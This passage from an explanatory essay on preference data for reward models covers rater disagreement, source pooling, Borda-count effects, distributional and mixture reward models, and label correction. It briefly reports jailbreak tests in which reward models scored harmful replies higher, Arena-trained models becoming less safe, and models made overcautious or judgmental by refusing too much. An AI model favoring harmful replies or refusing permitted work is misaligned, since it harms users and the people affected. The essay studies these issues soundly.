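| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts and crowdworkers favored the same traits. For four of the five, the experts' figures are about 12% to 16% closer to zero than the crowdworkers'. This would happen if experts had the same tastes but more often chose for another reason, such as accuracy, which takes expertise to judge, or if they chose less consistently. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts follow simpler rules of thumb.

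Arena's visitors also make similar choices to experts. When Berkeley students rejudged Arena battles, they usually agreed with the original voters. *VisionArena* (2024) found the same for conversations about images. With ties excluded, users agreed with doctoral students 72% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. For ordinary chatbot replies, replacing one group of raters with another seems to change the average preference only a little.

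For literary writing, the choice of raters can change which text wins. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had writers and AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. One group of 28 writers trained in leading American creative-writing programs and another of 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own.

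The published odds ratios for writing quality correspond to roughly these shares of choices in favor of the AI excerpt:

| How the model learned the author's style | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples in the prompt | 27% | 57% |
| From further training on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

When the models were given only a prompt, the two groups had opposite preferences. The prompts and excerpts can't explain this reversal, because both groups saw the same ones. Noise can't explain it either, because although general readers hardly agreed with one another, their preference for AI was statistically significantly above the 50% expected from random choices.

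The reversal disappeared after the models had further training, although the groups of readers hadn't changed. Trained writers had marked down excerpts that software could recognize as machine-written, whereas general readers hadn't. The further training made such excerpts rare. So the raters caused the reversal, but only with a certain kind of text. There may be no general answer to whether the raters or the task matter more, because the effect of each can depend on the other.

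People's explanations for their choices fit this account. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy an excerpt was to follow, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) draws on five public datasets to argue that a similar divide among readers explains why earlier studies of AI stories reached opposite conclusions.

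Still, the experiment can't separate the effects of people from the effects of norms. Creative-writing programs teach students what to admire, so the trained writers may have brought their profession's norms with them. Imitating a novelist is also a very different task from explaining how to remove a wine stain.

### Opposite winners, identical rankings

Two groups can have similar average preferences and still disagree on many individual pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) counted these disagreements in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. To avoid settling disagreements within a group, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

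Jha got similar results with the data from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts, mostly graduate students, judged some of the same answers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

The rate of opposite winners depends heavily on which pairs are included. Across all of MultiPref, it ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how disagreements between two members of the same group are counted. Jha regards the 9.2% rate among unanimous pairs as a minimum because those pairs are probably easier to judge, but counting every split as a tie gives a lower rate.

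Ordinary inconsistency could produce the 9.2% without any clash between expert and popular taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who pick their usual favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choices at this rate, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

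Now imagine that all four of a pair's raters in MultiPref have the same favorite, and each picks it 80% of the time. Among the cases where both groups are unanimous, the share with opposite winners would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2} \approx 11\%$$

Two groups with identical tastes could therefore disagree about as often as the experts and crowdworkers did. Real pairs vary in how close they are, so this is only an illustration. A direct check would compare two groups of experts, but MultiPref has just two experts per pair. Jha's result is good evidence that a single label depends heavily on who gave it, but much weaker evidence that expertise made the difference.

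Despite these disagreements, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order, as did the two groups in the MT-Bench data. This is possible because a ranking is based on averages. Suppose changing the raters turns five of a model's losses into wins and four of its wins into losses over 100 comparisons. Nine labels have changed, but the model's win rate has risen by only one percentage point.

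In MultiPref, replacing experts with crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two neighboring models trade places only if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap $g$ between them. Jha estimates that such relative changes have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the chance of a swap is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 4.3 points leaves a 5% chance of a swap, and a gap of 0.8 points leaves a 38% chance. Rankings with more models have smaller gaps and more neighbors that could swap. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range as MultiPref's six, the probability of at least one change would be 0.86. With twenty models, a change would be almost certain.

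The figure of 0.86 is rough. MultiPref's closest two models were 0.8 points apart, so by this formula the six-model ranking had at least a 38% chance of changing. When Jha repeatedly resampled the actual data, the order changed only 28% of the time, which suggests that the formula overstates the risk. However, models on real leaderboards are often closer together than Jha assumed. Either way, a stable ranking of a few well-separated models is little evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

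Developers often check AI judges by measuring how well they agree with people, so it matters which people they use. Jha tested three models as judges, two from the Qwen family and Google's Gemma 4. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict with the replies in either order, it agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When Jha included all the comparisons, the gap shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could not be distinguished from zero.

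The cause is unknown. Jha raises the possibility that the judges learned from crowdworkers' preferences. Another possibility is that crowdworkers' choices are easier to predict from visible traits such as length, as Findeis's figures suggest. The order of the replies mattered more than the choice of human group. Swapping the two replies reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs.

### Answers without a settled preference

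All these explanations assume that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the source of the 44 cases in which PRISM participants gave identical replies very different scores. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to cooperate or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

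Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and that neutrality could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions depend on the definitions, though, because changing the score for a greeting almost automatically counts as a non-attitude.

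In a broader search of PRISM, scores that the same person gave to nearly identical conversations differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). Inconsistency is therefore common enough to matter, although most repeated scores were fairly close.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

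The inconsistent raters pulled the results toward leniency, whereas random choices would have pulled them toward an even split, so their inconsistency didn't simply average out. A source with many inconsistent raters could seem more permissive than another even if raters in both had the same considered views.

But consistent raters don't necessarily have good judgment. Someone who gives every prompt a score near 100 will look very consistent on a scale that stops at 100, so removing inconsistent raters may favor people who find everything harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher than the other half, but keeping only the consistent half would raise the average by only about half that amount. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

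They also accept that many choices between chatbot replies reflect stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. Arena voters' dislike of refusals is probably one of these, because people without a real preference wouldn't reject the same thing seven times out of eight. A mild liking for jokes is more likely to be a preference that people construct on the spot. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether Redditors "really" like jokes more than crowdworkers do, since both groups might be responding to the setting.

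### An experiment that could separate the causes

The evidence that replies and instructions cause reversals is the strongest, because researchers have changed each while holding other things fixed. Different groups can also choose opposite winners from identical pairs, at least in literary writing. The evidence on prompts is less direct. PRISM's participants ranked models differently in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, but the replies changed along with the questions.

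Norms have the least support, although they are the explanation that the word "culture" suggests. Regulars of r/wallstreetbets write more politely in r/stocks, but that doesn't show they would vote differently on the same comment there. None of the experiments described here showed the same joke to all four kinds of source, so the reversal over jokes remains unexplained.

Existing datasets can't fill this gap. Jha had hoped to include PRISM, but only one person rated each of its conversations. HelpSteer2 published average scores without identifying the raters. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for many prompts, but the raters all come from the same source.

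An experiment could settle the question by showing the same pairs of replies to Reddit users, paid contractors, Arena visitors and a recruited panel. The replies in each pair should differ in only one trait. To test humor, the experiment could pair a useful answer about wine stains with the same answer plus a joke at the end, and separately with a joke that replaces the advice. This would show whether raters dislike humor or only dislike losing the advice.

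*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) asked Prolific participants to judge replies altered in structure, jargon, length or sycophancy. It also told them to pay close attention to formatting and to justify their choices in detail, which may have made formatting seem more important to them.

The new experiment should therefore vary the instructions separately. Within each source, chance would decide whether a rater received no criteria, a request to follow personal taste, or a detailed rubric. With $S$ for the source and $I$ for the instructions, the analysis could estimate

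$$\Pr(\text{reply with the joke wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_S + \gamma_I + \delta_{S,I})$$

If instructions cause the reversal, the differences between sources should disappear once everyone has the same instructions, and $\beta_S$ should be close to zero. The term $\delta_{S,I}$ lets the effect of instructions vary by source. If the sources agree under every instruction, the original prompts and replies are the most likely explanation for the reversal.

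To separate the effect of people from that of norms, the researchers could show some of the same people the same pair twice, once laid out as a Reddit thread and once as a chatbot comparison. If a person's preference changed with the layout, that would point to norms; otherwise, it would point to the people. Repeating some pairs after several days would measure noise, and having at least four raters from each source judge every pair would provide the baseline that MultiPref lacks.

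Detecting a small reversal takes a modest amount of data. If a joke wins 53% of the time at one source and 47% at another, about 1,100 independent judgments from each source would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. HH-RLHF alone contains 169,352 comparisons.

Reproducing the conditions at each source is the harder problem. Redditors normally vote in public threads where they can see a comment's score, and they may behave differently in a survey. Arena's visitors normally judge answers to their own questions, so giving them someone else's questions changes one of the conditions under study. The experiment could measure how much of each source's taste persists when its users rate in a common setting, but any part that disappears there would have to be studied on the sites themselves.

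## What a reward model learns when its sources disagree

Developers can train on several sources without knowing why their raters disagree. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from four public preference collections covering conversation, math and code. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, including 10,000 from the human-rated dataset HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. Sources can reward opposite things, as Movva and colleagues found with jokes and informality, but a standard reward model gives each reply only one score.

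### Averaging two sources

Suppose a joking reply beats a plain one 60% of the time in source A and 35% of the time in source B, and nothing in the text shows which source a pair came from. If a share $w$ of the pairs comes from A, the joke's pooled win rate is a weighted average, as with a mix of subreddits:

$$P = 0.60\,w + 0.35\,(1-w)$$

Training adjusts the gap between the two scores until it reaches $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives this pooled rate, $P$.

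| Share of pairs from A | Joke's pooled win rate | Joke's score minus plain reply's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |

With a 60/40 mix, the model learns no preference between the joke and the plain reply, just as it would if every rater had chosen at random. It predicts 50% of the choices correctly. A model that could tell the sources apart would get 62% right by picking the joke in A and the plain reply in B.

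More data or a larger network can't recover the difference. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, proved that if raters belong to $K$ groups, each supplying at least a share $\rho$ of the labels, a single Bradley–Terry model pays an extra average penalty of at least

$$2\rho K \cdot \mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_K)$$

where $p_k$ is the rate at which group $k$ prefers one reply to the other. In the 60/40 mix this minimum is 0.025, and the actual extra penalty is 0.030. That is small next to the total penalty of 0.69, so a developer watching only the training loss could easily miss the conflict.

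### Why the pooled model counts votes

With three or more replies, the pooled model can even rank a reply below one that it beats head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats. For a reply $a$ among $n$ replies, the count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

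$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any reply. Actual reward model training only approximates these conditions.

The reason lies in what training does to the scores. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \text{ beats } b)$$

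Suppose reply $a$ has more actual wins than reply $c$, but the model scores it no higher. The model would then give $a$ no better chance than $c$ of beating any other reply, and at most an even chance of beating $c$. So $a$'s predicted wins couldn't exceed $c$'s, which contradicts the equation. The reply with more wins must therefore have the higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank a joking reply first, a plain one second and a formal one last, while the other 40% rank the plain reply first, the formal one second and the joking one last. A reply gets one point for each reply a rater ranks below it.

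| Reply | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Formal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Joking beats plain 60% of the time, yet the pooled model ranks plain first. Solving the equations gives plain a score about 0.31 higher than joking's, so the model predicts that joking will beat plain only 42% of the time.

The formal reply causes this reversal, although nobody ranks it first. Without it, the joking reply would win. The joking reply would also win if more than half of all comparisons, instead of a third, were between the joking and plain replies. The winner therefore depends partly on which replies the developer chose to compare.

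Putting plain first is a defensible compromise, since no one ranks it last. But Borda count ignores how much each rater cares, which is why information about the Pell Grant loses in the college-admissions example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, as carelessness might.

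Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If everyone in the joking camp chose formal over plain, against their real preference, joking would keep its 1.2 points while formal rose to 1.0 and plain fell to 0.8. To do this, raters would need to know roughly what others prefer.

Comparisons between two replies can hide a conflict completely. If half the raters rank a joking reply first, a plain one second and a formal one third, and the other half rank them in the opposite order, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings of the three would expose the two camps, because the plain reply would always come second. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that three-way preferences are necessary when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record.

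### Dataset sizes as votes

In the two-source example, the reward model scores the joke higher if source A supplies more than 60% of the pairs that set a joke against a plain reply. The outcome depends on the sizes of the datasets, and nobody has asked the raters or the chatbot's future users whether A's norm should prevail.

Practical decisions often set those sizes. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a mixture of six datasets. They had cut the larger ones to the size of the UltraFeedback dataset for an earlier comparison, partly to save computing power, so four of the six, including Stack Exchange and HH-RLHF, contributed 60,908 pairs each. Stack Exchange therefore supplied 23% of the mixture. Its share would have been 55% with the 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs and the full versions of the other datasets that they had used elsewhere in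 the study.

Developers can also set weights on purpose. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each example and cut test loss on science, math and coding preferences by 15% compared with equal weights.

### When the prompt gives the source away

The averages above assume that the text contains no clue to the source. If it does, the model can learn a different preference for each kind of prompt. For a prompt $x$, the best prediction is

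$$P(\text{joke wins} \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\; p_s(x)$$

where $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability that a pair with this prompt came from source $s$, and $p_s(x)$ is the joke's win rate there. Take the 60/40 mix again, and suppose that long, chatty questions are nine times as common in A as in B. About 93% of such questions then come from A, and the model predicts that the joke will win 58% of the time, close to A's own 60%. For a short question that is equally common in both sources, the prediction stays at 50%.

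Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this effect when they tried to demonstrate hidden context with HH-RLHF. Models trained on both halves distinguished the provocative prompts in the harmlessness half from ordinary requests and scored replies by the standard that fit each prompt. To stop the prompts from revealing which standard applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Their results on conflicting labels therefore come from a dataset they altered to make the conflict harder to resolve.

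A reward model can rely on the type of prompt to infer which standard applies only while each type keeps the same standard. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) varied how consistently each type of prompt was judged by the same standard. They told the reward models whether helpfulness or harmlessness applied to each pair. When each type of prompt always had the same standard in training, the models did well on new pairs that followed this pattern. But their accuracy fell below 55% when a prompt of one type came with the other standard. The models had apparently relied on the prompt instead of learning what each standard meant.

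Accuracy on these mismatched pairs improved as the training data included more of them. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt also helped, but only when the training data contained some mismatches.

If someone who enjoys Reddit's banter types a short request like those in HH-RLHF, the reward model will probably apply the norms of HH-RLHF's contractors instead of Reddit's. During training, the model can also identify the source from the replies, since people wrote Reddit's and models wrote HH-RLHF's. That clue is much less useful later, when the same chatbot writes every reply that the reward model scores.

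### What happened in training

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of individual sources by tuning the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, on each of 14 preference datasets. They used direct preference optimization. These are some of the resulting scores, where higher is better:

| Training data | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
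| SHP-2 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| Stack Exchange | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Arena, 2023 release | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Arena, 2024 release | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback (labeled by GPT-4) | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

Training on Arena's votes made the model better at following instructions but much less safe. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies. Part of the drop in safety could instead come from volunteers disliking refusals, because one of the two safety tests checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

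The training method mattered as well. When the researchers trained a separate reward model on the 2023 Arena votes and used it for reinforcement learning, the safety score fell only to 79.4. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and replies, so the table shows how training on each one affected this model but can't isolate the effect of the raters' norms.

Training on the mixture of six datasets made the reward model better at predicting varied preferences but didn't produce a better chatbot. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mixture scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the preferred reply in pairs from many sources. One trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 61.0. But the chatbot trained with the mixed reward model averaged 61.6 across all the evaluations, slightly below the 62.2 of the chatbot trained with the UltraFeedback model. The reinforcement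 learning used UltraFeedback's prompts, which may have favored the UltraFeedback reward model, but a broader set of prompts didn't help the mixed one.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open datasets, including UltraFeedback, under identical training conditions. They then selected examples from all five to build a mixture, UltraMix. It is 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks, so combining sources can help, at least after careful selection.

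Part of that selection relied on a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets. Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements largely as label errors. Some probably are, but the reward model was trained on a mixture of preference datasets. If a label reflects a norm that was rare in that mixture, the model may disagree with it even though the rater chose carefully. A second reward model gave similar results, which makes a quirk of one model less likely but doesn't rule out norms that both share.

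### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which replaces each reply's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the model gives each reply a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

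where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A reply that everyone finds mediocre and one that people either love or hate may have the same mean, but the divisive one should have a larger standard deviation. Another version, called categorical, spreads each reply's probability over ten fixed scores.

These ranges can reveal a conflict without any record of who labeled what. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that the text accounted for. With the mean-and-deviation version, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when they combined the two.

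They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, a reward model scored a safe reply and a harmful one. "Cautious" models in the table compare replies by a low score in each range (the first percentile) instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
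| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new versions represented the disagreement, but they favored harmful replies more often than the standard model until the researchers made them cautious. The test covered only the reward models' scores, not the behavior of a chatbot trained on those scores.

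Caution makes sense when one group considers a reply dangerous, but it would also penalize a joke that 60% of people love and 40% dislike. A chatbot trained this way might learn to give replies that no source strongly dislikes but few people enjoy.

MiCRo, the system that Shen and colleagues built, instead tries to learn the different preferences separately. It has several reward models, called heads, and a router that decides how much weight each head gets for a given prompt:

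$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(a) - r_k(b))}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the weight of head $k$, and the weights add up to 1. The heads learn from ordinary preference pairs without group labels. The router then learns from a small number of examples that state what the user wants, 50 for each quality such as humor or clarity.

On RPR, a dataset in which each pair of replies comes with a stated criterion, MiCRo chose the right reply 82% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a single reward model. When the criterion was scientific rigor, the single model was right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing, because pooling had taught it the opposite of what those users wanted. MiCRo reached 81% on that criterion but did worse than the single model on creativity and storytelling.

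The conditions favored MiCRo. Shen and colleagues had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so conflicts made up a larger share of the data, and MiCRo's router received extra information about what users wanted. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo's lead was smaller, at 78% to 76%. When the researchers trained on other datasets and tested on RPR's unfamiliar criteria, MiCRo led by 4 percentage points in one case and 1 in the other.

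*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models for robot control and reports more reliable results than with a single model. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for models that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

MiCRo's router depends on users saying what they want, which people asking about wine stains rarely do. Its heads are also unlabeled, and one of them might learn a harmful preference. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each head on safety data such as HH-RLHF and switching off any that scores rejected replies unusually high. A developer who did this with HH-RLHF would let Anthropic's crowdworkers overrule the other sources, which may be right for dangerous requests but is harder to justify for jokes.

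## Choosing, correcting and weighting sources

A developer who drops a dataset, reverses some of its labels or gives it less weight is deciding whose norms the model will follow. Researchers disagree about whose norms should count. Some would use the norms of the people who use the model, and others would use those of the wider public. Others trust qualified judges, or would write the norm down and use raters only to apply it.

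### Whose norms should count

People who ask a question know what they wanted from the answer and are affected by it. Arena relies on this when it lets visitors judge replies to their own prompts. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to researchers, who ask about scientific literature, compare two answers with citations, and vote for the one that better meets their need. By this reasoning, a chatbot for a joke forum and one for a bank's customers should follow different norms.

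But a chatbot also affects people who never use it. The tenant who planned to post fake reviews might have liked a reply that approved of the plan, but the landlord did not get to rate it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) would ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system affects. Since nobody can ask everyone, they suggest representative samples, citizens' assemblies, elected representatives, or letting people delegate their say. They expect broader input to be fairer, to catch considerations that a narrow group would miss, and to win wider acceptance.

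A representative panel still needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda count, which ordinary reward model training approximates, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. B wins under a third rule, ranked pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that voting theory helps by making the assumptions behind such rules explicit. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes protecting minorities by learning a separate reward model for each group and training the chatbot to raise the lowest group's score. The method infers the groups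 from the raters' choices, so the developer needs to know only which votes came from the same rater.

The argument for qualified judges is that a majority can be wrong about facts, such as the size of a cake pan. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers as judges, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. A second expert in a related field agreed with 82% of a sample of their votes. When researchers rejudged their own examples at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

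These researchers also seem to have read the answers closely. On SciArena, supporting citations helped an answer (a weight of 0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it (−0.154). On Search Arena, where visitors compare chatbots that can search the web, irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Length also had a smaller weight on SciArena (0.141) than on Chatbot Arena (0.25). Expertise may not explain all of this, because SciArena also strips the formatting from answers and attracts different questions.

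Experts don't all share the same norms, either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found different preferences about length and content than SciArena did, probably because the annotators, the setup and the responses all differed. The paper also notes that researchers often leave experts to choose their own criteria and expect the reward model to learn them.

Writing the norm down avoids that guesswork. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that annotators without precise instructions can make a model overcautious or judgmental. At OpenAI, they had an AI model grade replies against explicit rules, such as a rule that refusals should not be judgmental. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds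 that the public can read and dispute a written principle but can't see the reasons behind a crowdworker's choice.

The public can also help write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements gathered from the public. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own principles. But this is a form of majority rule, since the principles most participants choose apply to everyone.

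*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) takes the written approach furthest and treats any remaining disagreement between raters as a gap in the definition. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) combines written criteria with expertise by having annotators with legal knowledge write a rubric for each task. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as predicting a defendant's sentence, a program scores the responses, and an annotator then checks each pair against the rubric. The dataset keeps only the pairs on which the annotator and the program agree. This makes its labels consistent, but it can't show where competent lawyers differ.

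Agreement with a rule also doesn't make the rule right. Röttger's detailed guidelines made people label hate speech consistently, and would probably have done so even with a poor definition.

### When a developer may overrule its raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right choice depends on the question. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide as a representative sample of the public. The table applies these roles to Coyne's examples; the last column follows from the definitions.

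| Question | Role of the raters | When the developer may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's judgment, perhaps with evidence of customers' tastes | Whenever it disagrees |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Provide evidence of a fact | When it has better evidence |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Provide evidence of community standards | When it has better evidence of those standards |
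| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Decide on the public's behalf | Not merely because it disagrees |

Coyne leaves style to developers largely because they own the product. Ownership gives them the right to choose, but a company that wants satisfied customers will still need their votes to decide which style to use. The election example is less convincing, because Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, yet a representative panel could vote to have the chatbot avoid stating it.

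Mixing the roles causes problems. For example, a developer that recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with the developer gets neither a faithful copy of its own views nor a fair sample of the public's. It may also appear to have handed over responsibility for decisions it still controls. Coyne therefore recommends splitting feedback into separate qualities, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. The developer must still decide how to weigh these qualities against each other, and Coyne would apply the same three roles to that decision.

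### Reversing labels

Movva and colleagues reversed some of Arena's votes to make a reward model safer. They ranked the response pairs by the strength of the feature for refusing a request and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels so that the refusal became the preferred response. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right. The model trained on the original votes got 8.9%, so it had learned to favor unsafe responses. With 1,000 labels reversed, it got 46.2%. Its results on other skills, including math and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

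They also recalculated Arena's ranking with corrected votes. Sixteen of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points, enough to turn an even match into a 57% chance of winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

This shows that a small number of votes can do a lot of damage, but not that all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers chose which votes to reverse using a feature whose description is only approximate, and the benchmark that confirmed the improvement has its own standard of safety.

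That hardly matters for some requests, such as help with hurting someone, where the victim's interests outweigh the voter's preference for a chatbot that complies. But reversing the vote on the black comedy about the plane-crash survivor would teach the reward model that refusing is better, although it's hard to say whom the comedy would harm. In Coyne's scheme, whether the piece is offensive depends on community standards, so the developer should find out what the community thinks.

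A developer who is unsure about a vote can delete it, as Meta did with its annotators' unsafe choices. Deleting such a vote stops it from teaching the model that complying is better, but doesn't teach the model that refusing is better. A fair test of either correction would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model can score well on safety by refusing too much.

Corrected rankings need a clear label. Like style control, the correction changes what the ranking measures, so it no longer shows which chatbots the voters preferred.

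### Learning a weight for each vote

Driss and colleagues, four of whose seven authors are affiliated with Arena, don't decide vote by vote which labels are wrong. They choose a small target dataset that they trust and let its labels determine how much each vote counts. With a weight $w_i$ for each training example $z_i$, the reward model minimizes

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell(z_i; \theta)$$

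where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. Every weight starts at 1. After some training, the researchers measure the model's average penalty $L'$ on the target set and calculate how it would have changed if each example had counted slightly more. They then adjust the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

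Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the derivative for a vote is 2, that vote was making the model worse on the target set, and its weight falls from 1 to 0.8. If the derivative is −2, the weight rises to 1.2.

The derivative is easiest to understand for a training run with a single step of size $\epsilon$, which takes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$:

$$\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i} = -\epsilon\, \nabla L'(\theta') \cdot \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta)$$

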